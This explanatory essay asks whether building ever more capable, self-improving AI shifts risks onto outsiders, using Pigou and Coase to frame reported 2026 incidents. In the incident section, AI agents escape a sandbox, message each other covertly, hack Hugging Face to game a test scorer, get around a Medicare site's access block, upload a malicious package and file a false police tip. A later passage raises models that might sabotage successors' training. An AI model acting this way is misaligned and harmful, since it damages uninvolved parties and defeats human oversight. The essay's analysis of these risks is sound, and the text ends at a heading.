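# Does developing ever more capable, self-improving AI impose unpriced risks on others?

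## What does it mean for a risk to be unpriced?

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people outside the decision and does not show up in what the decision-maker pays or earns. In the textbook example, a factory owner pays for coal and labour but not for the extra washing that neighbours have to do because of the smoke. Economists and policy writers now ask whether developing artificial intelligence (AI) also creates externalities. They focus on frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable AI models of their time. These companies earn money from their models, but if a model helped somebody make a biological weapon or escaped human control, most of the victims would have had no say in building it and no share in the profits.

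The comparison reached the general press on 27 September 2026, when an opinion column in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, compared frontier AI to the smoking factory. The column responded to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent safety evaluators and common standards. In July, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) had already listed catastrophic risk among the costs that AI companies may be shifting onto others. Whether the comparison holds depends on some economics that is easy to get slightly wrong.

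### The factory

Suppose a factory sells soap at $100 a ton. Each additional ton costs the owner more to make than the last, and the smoke from making each ton does $25 of damage next door.

| Ton | Owner's cost | Damage to neighbours | Cost to everyone | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $50 | $25 | $75 | $100 |
| 2nd | $65 | $25 | $90 | $100 |
| 3rd | $80 | $25 | $105 | $100 |
| 4th | $95 | $25 | $120 | $100 |
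| 5th | $110 | $25 | $135 | $100 |

The owner looks at the second column and makes four tons. If everyone's costs are counted, the factory should stop at two. The third and fourth tons together earn the owner $25 and cost the neighbours $50, so they leave the town as a whole $25 poorer. If the owner had to pay $25 for every ton, he would stop at two. Economists say that such a charge internalises the cost, because it makes the decision-maker bear what would otherwise fall on others. The first two tons would still cause the neighbours $50 of smoke damage, but the objection is only to the third and fourth. Similarly, arguing that AI imposes external costs doesn't mean arguing that there should be no AI.

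In *The Economics of Welfare*, the British economist Arthur Pigou described a gap between the return an investor gets from a little more investment and the return everybody gets. He cited a 1918 investigation that compared washing costs in working-class homes in smoky Manchester and clean Harrogate. The Manchester households each spent an extra 7½ pence a week on fuel and washing materials. Across a city of three quarters of a million people, this came to more than £290,000 a year, not counting the extra labour, and none of it appeared in any factory's accounts.

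### From a harm to a chance of harm

The same problem arises if the factory produces no smoke but has a storage tank that could explode. If each ton of soap carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion that would do $25,000 of damage next door, the expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, is $25 a ton. The table therefore stays the same, and the owner still makes two tons too many.

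At four tons a year, the factory has about a two in three chance of running for a century without an explosion. Even if it does, an insurer covering the neighbours' houses would have had to charge $25 a ton to break even. Neighbours without a policy are in effect insuring the factory themselves, without collecting a premium. The risk is therefore a cost to them even when nothing goes wrong, and it is unpriced because nobody pays them to bear it. A worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay also bears a risk, but that risk is priced because he is paid to take it.

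People also spend money on guarding against disasters that never arrive. When foreign investments stirred up trouble between states, Pigou wanted to charge against their returns the cost of preparing for war as well as the cost of any war that followed. Faivre and Cen also count public fear of an AI catastrophe as a cost in itself. That seems shakier, because expected harm does not depend on whether anyone is frightened. People can be afraid of harmless things, and, as Faivre and Cen note, developers can feed the fear by boasting of how powerful their models are.

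The risk of an AI catastrophe is hard to price for two reasons. First, a catastrophe here means an outcome too large to compensate for afterwards, such as mass death, extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The owner of the tank can pay $25,000 after the explosion, but any payment or precaution for a catastrophe has to come before it. Second, there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a probability, so the estimates are inherently speculative, as Faivre and Cen say. The lack of a record doesn't show that the probability is either zero or large.

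The hazard rate describes risk over time. It is the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard rate of 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent over a year, slightly less than 12 because each month's 1 percent applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet. Over ten years, the total reaches about 70 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a risk that looks small in any given month can dominate a decision about the next decade. The hazard rate could also rise as systems grow more capable and fall as safety methods improve.

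### Losses that work only through prices

Many people lose out from new technology without suffering an externality in the sense that matters here. AIER, a US free-market think tank, illustrates the difference with an example. If Sarah carelessly does $1,000 of damage to Silas's car, she owes him for it. If she instead puts her own car up for sale, and the extra competition lowers the price Silas can get for his by $1,000, she owes him nothing. Silas loses $1,000 in both cases, but nobody gains from the damage, whereas the lower price saves the buyer of his car $1,000.

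Economists call a loss of the second sort a pecuniary externality, and most of them do not count it as a reason to restrain anyone. They worry about "technical" externalities, which *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010), an International Monetary Fund explainer, describes as effects on what other people can consume or produce that the product's price leaves out. Canal owners had wanted compensation from the railways, and towns with gasworks had tried to hold up electric lighting. Pigou argued that their losses were not part of the social cost of the new methods, because customers gained through lower prices what the old producers lost. So when a better AI model takes customers from a rival software firm, the rival's lost sales do not count as a social cost.

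This test is difficult to apply to job losses. By Pigou's reasoning, a worker whose skill loses its value seems to be in much the same position as the canal owner. He noted that the opposite view would justify banning labour-saving machines until the last of the skilled mechanics had died. Faivre and Cen accept that replacing labour is not itself an externality, but they argue that it creates externalities because governments collect less payroll tax and pay out more in support, while the firm that automated keeps the savings.

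*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) makes a bolder claim, that excessive automation hurts owners as well as workers. Workers are also customers, so a firm that lays people off also reduces its competitors' sales. Under the paper's illustrative values, a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so a firm saves $70 by automating it. The displaced worker replaces 30 percent of the lost income through new work or benefits, which leaves a $70 shortfall. The worker would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten firms share those sales equally, the firm that automated loses $3.50 and its rivals lose $31.50. Each further task costs more to convert to AI than the one before. A single firm will keep automating until the next task costs $66.50 to convert (the $70 saving minus its own $3.50 loss), but the ten firms together would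 earn the most by stopping at $35. They therefore automate nearly twice as much as would maximize their combined profit.

It is an ingenious model, but I would not build the case on it, and neither should a reader who takes Pigou's test seriously.

In the baseline model, each firm's output stays fixed, so the lost demand lowers the price. Anyone who still has an income can then buy the same goods for less, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas track only owners' profits and workers' money income, and neither includes that gain. The baseline also assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products, although the two economists report that the distortion remains when they relax this assumption.

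Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* also finds that automation can be excessive, but for a different reason. Displaced workers are slow to find new jobs and cannot borrow enough to support themselves until they do, and firms ignore the hardship this causes. A loss that works through wages becomes a real inefficiency here because the credit market that would have cushioned it is missing. Economists therefore have respectable arguments on both sides of whether job losses are an unpriced harm. The harm from an engineered pathogen or a crippled power grid is a clearer case, because no buyer receives an equal gain. The argument that AI imposes unpriced risks is stronger when it is based on accidents, attacks and loss of control than when it is based on job losses.

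### Why the parties cannot simply strike a bargain

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that economists following Pigou had framed the problem badly. Sparing a factory's neighbours harms the factory, he argued, so the question is which harm to allow. He showed that under ideal conditions the two sides would resolve the conflict by bargaining with each other.

Coase's example is a cattle-raiser whose herd strays onto a farmer's land. A third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, keeping that steer costs him $3 in damages. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of the steer, which he gives up by keeping it. Either way the steer costs him $3, and he keeps it only if the meat is worth more than that. The law therefore affects who ends up richer but not the size of the herd.

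All this assumes that bargaining is free, which Coase called very unrealistic. People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. A farmer and a cattle-raiser can manage that. But suppose avoiding the extra risk from one new AI model were worth $10 to each person alive. The total would exceed $80 billion, yet hardly anyone would spend an afternoon negotiating over $10, and everyone could hope that the others would pay. Many of those at risk are not born yet and cannot sign a contract. Coase also thought that a bargain needs a settled starting point, and no one has settled whether developers have a right to expose people to the risk or people have a right to be free of it. After a catastrophe, there might also be no court left to enforce the contract.

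Coase accepted that regulation could work better than bargaining when smoke affects many people. He also warned that regulators are costly and make mistakes, and that doing nothing is sometimes the least costly choice. Evidence that AI development has an external cost is therefore not enough to show that any particular law would help. His point that harm runs both ways also applies, since slowing a developer down imposes a loss on the people who would have used its products.

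### The argument about AI

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend and stay within the limits they set. A model that behaves well in testing but breaks its limits on an unfamiliar task is not aligned. The factory owner can buy a better valve for his tank and know roughly how much safer it makes the neighbours. Frontier developers have no safety measure whose effect they can estimate as well. According to the column in The National, their engineers can test models and add safeguards, but cannot always explain why a capability has emerged or predict every way a model might behave.

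In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. It ranges from models writing some of the code for their successors to a cycle that runs with no human involvement. The worry is that it could shorten the time between generations, leaving people less time to test each one, and that a flaw in one generation could carry over into those it helps to build.

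With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Developing more capable AI, partly with the help of AI, creates a risk of serious harm, up to and including catastrophe.
2. No existing method of alignment is reliable enough to remove that risk.
3. Most of the harm would fall on people outside the companies doing the developing.
4. Developers do not pay for the risk they create, whether through damages, insurance, taxes or anything else.
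5. The unpriced benefits that AI brings to outsiders do not offset the unpriced risk.

If all five hold, developers build more, or build faster, than they would if they had to bear the full cost of their decisions.

People dispute all of these premises. Some doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe, and others expect ordinary engineering to make systems dependable before they become dangerous. Developers would be among the victims of a catastrophe, which might be enough to make them careful, and they already lose money through lawsuits and lost customers when their products do harm. The dispute over benefits is the oldest. Pigou ranked scientific research and the improvement of industrial processes first among services whose providers go largely unpaid, and AI developers can plausibly claim to be doing both.

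## What harms have AI developers already caused to outsiders?

In 2026, AI systems broke into or interfered with the computers of several organisations that had no part in building or testing them. Most of the systems were agents, AI models that use tools such as a web browser to work through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. Their developers were still training or testing them. The people affected were not buying anything from the developer, so no price could have reflected the risk.

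### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents belonging to OpenAI broke into it.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them, and relied on a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to keep the agents off the internet. In a technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, was less involved.

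The agents got out of the sandbox on 8 July. They gained control of several groups of machines at Hugging Face less than 13 hours after first running code in one small part of its systems. They downloaded four private code repositories, copied some private data and collected passwords and keys for other parts of the business, including its internal messaging.

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved, and three of their researchers spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

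Errors in the test made many of these agents' tasks impossible to complete. The agents looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer instead, which led to the attack. METR thinks that the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents had worked out how to produce a passing answer within hours of making contact, but they broke into Hugging Face on the assumption that the scorer would also check how they had got it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

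OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It had to rely on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, for much of the reading, so the counts of agents and messages are best read as estimates. The break-in itself is not in doubt, since OpenAI describes it in more detail than METR does.

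Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several chances OpenAI had to prevent the breach. In May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar behaviour in an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired the damage, tightened some controls and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, the day before the agents got out.

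This is close to the factory owner's problem. OpenAI would have lost time and research by stopping the tests in June, while Hugging Face bore much of the damage from continuing them. This doesn't mean anyone at OpenAI reasoned that way, and its senior incident managers apparently didn't understand what the message board meant. But a company that expects to pay for the damage has more reason to make sure someone understands such evidence.

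Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while following up a separate alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and this was how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible (Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told the public on 21 July, ten days after the attack began.

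### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face at least noticed its intruder. The Australian government did not.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test. It visited a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When the site blocked its access to some of the information, the agent got around the block and read files that were not public. It saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it reached any patient's records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

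Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before turning to Medicare. The article's timeline, which draws on documents that the government later tabled in parliament, casts doubt on Marles's further statement that the agent's visits to other Australian sites looked entirely normal.

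OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, after searching its past tests and training runs. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, by emailing an inbox where the public can report security flaws. The agency's staff found the message the next afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long". OpenAI said it had needed the time to validate and investigate the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

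Australia paid for the response. Security analysts worked overnight to confirm the flaw, the country's signals intelligence agency helped with a forensic investigation, and the government set up a task force. Some of the cost was for work Australia needed to do anyway, since the website was old and the government already had a better-protected platform for the data. A more careful owner would have had less to clean up, which is Coase's point about harm running both ways. But the owner's carelessness doesn't justify the agent's presence on the site or the developer's long delay in telling anyone.

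### Other break-ins and a false murder tip

OpenAI's admission in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations between April and July, and disclosed this by early August. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* attributes the unauthorised access to a misconfigured outside testing environment that was left connected to the internet. CoinGape's *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Sent False Tip to Philadelphia Police* reports that the models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code, where outside programmers could download it. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases of unauthorised access.

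Tribune Online lists a similar case at Google, in which a Gemini model got onto the internet from a badly configured sandbox in May and broke into the systems of three companies.

On 18 July, another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was practising on randomly chosen websites when it came across a police form and reported an invented sighting of someone who matched a suspect's description. Anthropic had told it not to open accounts, buy things or enter personal information, but had not told it to avoid filling in forms. A spam filter caught the tip before any detective read it. Anthropic found out on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay that the police department called "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic's agents had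 also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which never processed them, according to Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police*.

Nobody knows how many such cases there have been, because the available counts leave out incidents that nobody has noticed or admitted. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some of these, such as the faked results, may have harmed no outsider. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against such incidents, counts 59 public ones between July 2025 and September 2026. In IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, it puts the median time from the first harmful action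 to disclosure at 70 days. Companies had fully explained the root cause in fewer than a quarter of the cases.

### Who paid

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead of suing, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). The computing power would go towards better defences against such attacks, so the figure is a poor measure of what the break-in cost. By early August, Delangue would say only that the two companies were having good talks.

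Delangue told CNN that he was not suing because cooperation was more important than conflict, and because his company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for a long legal fight with the largest AI developers, according to the Russian news report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). OpenAI was also one of his customers. Even a victim who knows who caused the damage may find it cheaper to absorb the loss than to sue.

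On 29 September, a third party, the New York non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a California court over the incident. LASST argues that OpenAI makes a practice of "externalizing the harms" of unsafe decisions (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), and says that it had to divert its own staff and money to deal with the incident. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computers without permission. It is not asking for damages, so Hugging Face would receive no money from this suit even if LASST won.

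OpenAI apologised for the Medicare hack in Australia and set up its own task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A government review led to plans for a new regulator and possible criminal penalties, but HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that OpenAI is not expected to face any consequences for the incident.

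Insurance spreads the cost of an attack by an AI agent but doesn't necessarily shift it back to the developer. The London law firm Stewarts argues in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that a victim's ordinary cyber policy may well cover the clean-up and lost business after such an attack, but the developer's own policies may not cover its liability to others. If so, the victim's insurer pays first, and its other customers eventually pay through their premiums.

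### Do developers pay in other ways?

Developers can fairly reply that these incidents harmed them considerably. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all work on the research model and models derived from it. It also rebuilt part of its computing infrastructure and hired the security firm CrowdStrike. White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had to apologise to an Australian parliamentary committee. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

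For this argument, the developer only has to expect to lose about as much as others lose through its actions, so it doesn't matter that none of the money went to Hugging Face. A charge on the soap factory's smoke would restrain its owner just as well if the money went to the town council instead of the neighbours. A developer might expect to lose that much from a break-in on this scale. OpenAI lost the use of a valuable model, and Hugging Face lost staff time and the secrecy of some code and data, so OpenAI's loss could easily have been larger.

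One weakness of these penalties is that they depend more on publicity than on harm. The warning signs in May and June did little to OpenAI's reputation because hardly anyone outside the company knew about them. The Medicare break-in came to light because OpenAI searched old records and reported what it found. A developer that had never looked would have kept its good name. METR's researchers acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and they say this affected some of their judgment calls, though not their conclusions. If reputation is the main penalty, a developer can reduce it by looking less hard for problems, which is easier than being more careful.

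### From small harms to large ones

The damage in all these cases was limited. Hugging Face contained the attack, the police never read the tip, and the files from the Medicare portal included no patient records. Some outsiders even benefited a little. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaws its agents had found in JFrog's widely used software and helped check the fixes, which should also protect JFrog's other customers. The tests also had a public purpose, because a developer that never measures how well its models can hack has little idea what safeguards they need. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

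The Anthropic break-ins and the Google case look largely like mistakes in setting up computers, since somebody left a connection open and the models used it. The economic analysis is the same whether or not a break-in resulted from such a mistake, because the damage to outsiders is the same. The cause does matter for predicting what might happen next, because setup mistakes are easy to fix.

The two OpenAI cases are harder to explain that way. At Hugging Face, the agents used previously unknown flaws to get past barriers that OpenAI had put up, and METR found that some agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report on the incident, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. On the Medicare portal, the agent had permission to use the internet and carried on after the site had refused it.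 Both cases support the argument's second premise, that no existing method reliably keeps AI systems within their limits.

These cases are much weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). One of METR's investigators was more worried, and in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one we get. Both could be right. The agents' only aim was a better test score, yet 700 of them spent days attacking a company that had nothing to do with the test. The targets were weak passwords and statistics, so the result was an expensive nuisance. A more capable system that behaved the same way could do far more damage, even if its intentions were no worse.

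## How large is the risk when AI helps build AI and alignment is unreliable?

The argument's first two premises are claims of fact, namely that developing AI with the help of AI creates a risk of serious harm and that no existing alignment method removes that risk.

Most technologies help to improve themselves in a loose sense. Toolmakers use lathes to make better lathes, for example, and this hasn't been catastrophic. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that a machine able to design better machines would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good had claimed in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if a company added no more researchers, chips or other resources. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

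### When a feedback loop fades and when it grows

Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency. If a better training method halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, efficiency has doubled. Higher efficiency gives the company a more capable AI for the same computing power, and that AI helps with research that raises efficiency further.

The strength of each link in this loop is measured by an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1 percent. Suppose a new method makes training 10 percent more efficient. The next model is then 5 percent more capable, which adds 8 percent to the company's effective research effort, and the extra effort eventually makes training another 8 percent more efficient. The three elasticities are 0.5 (5 divided by 10), 1.6 (8 divided by 5) and 1 (8 divided by 8). Their product is 0.8, so each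 round of improvement is four fifths the size of the last.

Now suppose that models become more useful in research, so that the same 5 percent gain in capability adds 12 percent to research effort. That elasticity then rises from 1.6 to 2.4, and the product rises to 1.2.

| Round | Efficiency gain, product 0.8 | Efficiency gain, product 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2nd | 8.0% | 12.0% |
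| 3rd | 6.4% | 14.4% |
| 4th | 5.1% | 17.3% |
| 5th | 4.1% | 20.7% |

If we simply add up the percentages, the total gain in the weaker loop never exceeds 50 percent. In the stronger loop, each round's gain is larger than the last. The elasticities multiply because each link can only pass on what reaches it, so one link close to zero stops the whole loop no matter how strong the others are.

The last link, which Cunningham and colleagues call the return to research, accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. It equals *a* / (1 − *s*), where *a* is the percentage increase in discoveries from 1 percent more effort, and *s* is the percentage increase from 1 percent more past progress. In the example, *a* is 1 and *s* is 0. If past progress used up the easy ideas, so that each additional 1 percent of it cut new discoveries by 1 percent, *s* would be −1. The return to research would halve, and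 the stronger loop would drop from 1.2 to 0.6. This is a serious possibility, because steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required an ever larger research effort.

### Where the loop stands now

Cunningham and colleagues quantify the loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one figure. They assume that algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year, as have the staff and chips devoted to research, so a given percentage increase in effort has produced about the same percentage increase in efficiency. Gaining one point on the index without more training chips takes roughly 15 percent more efficiency, and so roughly 15 percent more research effort. The loop sustains itself only if each point gained increases research effort by at least that much.

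They estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which is the result of compounding a 9 percent gain over 16 points.

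The paper calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and changing one input can change the answer. One estimate the paper lists, by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, has efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With only that figure changed, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and a gain of 9 percent would clear it. But Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true figure were twofold, the gain would be only about 4 percent a point. Their conclusion that the loop cannot yet sustain itself is reasonable, but the data behind it are poor.

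AI could more than double the pace of progress even if the feedback loop stays below the threshold at which it becomes self-sustaining. Nine divided by 15 gives a product of about 0.6, so a 10 percent gain from outside the loop eventually grows to about 25 percent. The definition also assumes that outside resources stay fixed, but real companies use the revenue from better models to keep buying chips.

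There are good reasons to expect the loop to hit obstacles. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing power on experiments and only 10 percent on final training runs, so researchers who write code faster may just have to wait for the same chips. AI may also help with some parts of the work and not others. If training involved two processes that used equal amounts of computing power, and AI improved one until it needed no computing power, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the neglected part holds it back. They also think AI might improve faster in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, than at messier work.

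But the loop also seems to be getting stronger. People were expected to remain the bottleneck in deciding what to do next in AI research. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on these decisions. Its 2025 models had the better idea half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, had the better idea 64 percent of the time.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold differently. He divides the boost that each improvement gives to later research by the rate at which further research gets harder. This ratio is like the reproduction number of a disease: improvements multiply above 1 and die out below it. In his model, a graph of benchmark scores can't show whether the ratio is above 1, because lots of money and chips can produce rapid progress even when it is below 1, and a company can pass 1 before anyone notices progress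 speeding up.

In Burtsev's model, spillovers between laboratories can also sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. Suppose each improvement at one laboratory leads to 0.6 of a further improvement there and, through published research and departing staff, 0.5 at a rival, and the same holds in reverse. Each improvement then leads to 1.1 further improvements across the two laboratories, which is above the threshold of one needed to sustain an acceleration. A company that had correctly judged its own loop to be below the threshold could therefore still be helping to push the whole industry over it.

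### What the laboratories measured

Anthropic says Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure is based on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Leading means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work, but Anthropic found no area in which it was fully autonomous.

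*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into categories. Claude then researched how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was. The figure therefore relies on Claude's assessment of its own role. It also measures the share of work rather than progress, and if Claude leads the easiest quarter of the work, the other three quarters may still determine how fast research advances.

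OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's own measure, its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour by mid-August. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The agents do a lot of work but still depend on people, who set the priorities and intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

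The best outside check came from METR, the research organisation that also examined the Hugging Face attack. It studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between 12 August and 29 October. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI but called that figure very uncertain.

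Like OpenAI in the Hugging Face investigation, Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's report. By METR's account, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He may well be right, but the removals leave the public relying on METR's judgment about how quickly the risk is growing.

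METR also cautioned that the benchmarks cover work that is easy to check, so the real improvement may be smaller than the scores suggest, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Its researchers saw no sign of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but they changed their minds about this several times during the study and had little confidence in their conclusion.

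The doubling doesn't necessarily contradict Cunningham's estimate, since a loop below the threshold can double the pace. But another METR finding suggests that the estimate may already be out of date. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At 15 percent a point, productivity doubles in five points. If the reports were accurate, and research effort rose as much as staff productivity, the loop would have passed the threshold unless the new model scored more than five points higher than Mythos 5.

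That condition is very uncertain, because the answers came from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and writing code 12 times as fast does not speed up the whole company by that much. Cunningham also works for METR, so his model and METR's assessment are less independent than if they came from separate teams.

Some readers drew stronger conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He is right to call the extrapolation naive, because it assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as those AI has already taken over.

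### What faster progress changes for outsiders

Faster AI development is not in itself harmful. Suppose it takes ten more generations of models to get from today's systems to a very capable one, and each generation carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. The total risk is just under 10 percent whether they take ten years or five, and in five years people would get the benefits sooner.

People use the time between generations of AI to find out what went wrong with the last one. If halving that time raised the risk from each generation to 2 percent, the total would be about 18 percent. Nobody knows how much a month of learning reduces the risk, but some kinds of learning depend on how fast people work. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare break-in. If models improve twice as fast, they change twice as much during a delay of that length. Courts, regulators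 and parliaments don't speed up when AI companies do, and Cunningham and colleagues list this lag among the main dangers of a rapid acceleration.

Safety research might speed up as well. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. That is true, but the effect depends on how developers divide their effort between safety and capability. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, as did 12 percent of the portion used for AI-driven research. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that these figures are conservative, because Anthropic counted work as capability research when it helped both equally. Safety research also tends to need less computing power. According to Globaia, METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power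 between the two, but Anthropic dropped this check before METR had reached any conclusions.

Self-improvement also means that outsiders need to worry about models they never see. Customers notice when a model they have bought misbehaves, but a company can use a model to build the next one without showing it to anybody. The models behind the acceleration that METR found were unreleased, and Anthropic had finished training them between July and October. The public could know almost nothing about them, yet an internal model can do damage outside the company, as one did at Hugging Face. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would come too late to prevent such damage.

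An internal model could also pass its faults on to later models. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, astrangeattractor raises the possibility that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments or tamper with the training of their successors. A model wouldn't need to be malicious to pass on a fault. One that had learned to satisfy an automatic scorer instead of doing the task, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in July, would be a poor choice for checking whether its successor had the same habit. If people no longer read most of the code or the results, they might not notice the problem for several generations of models.

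### How reliable is alignment?

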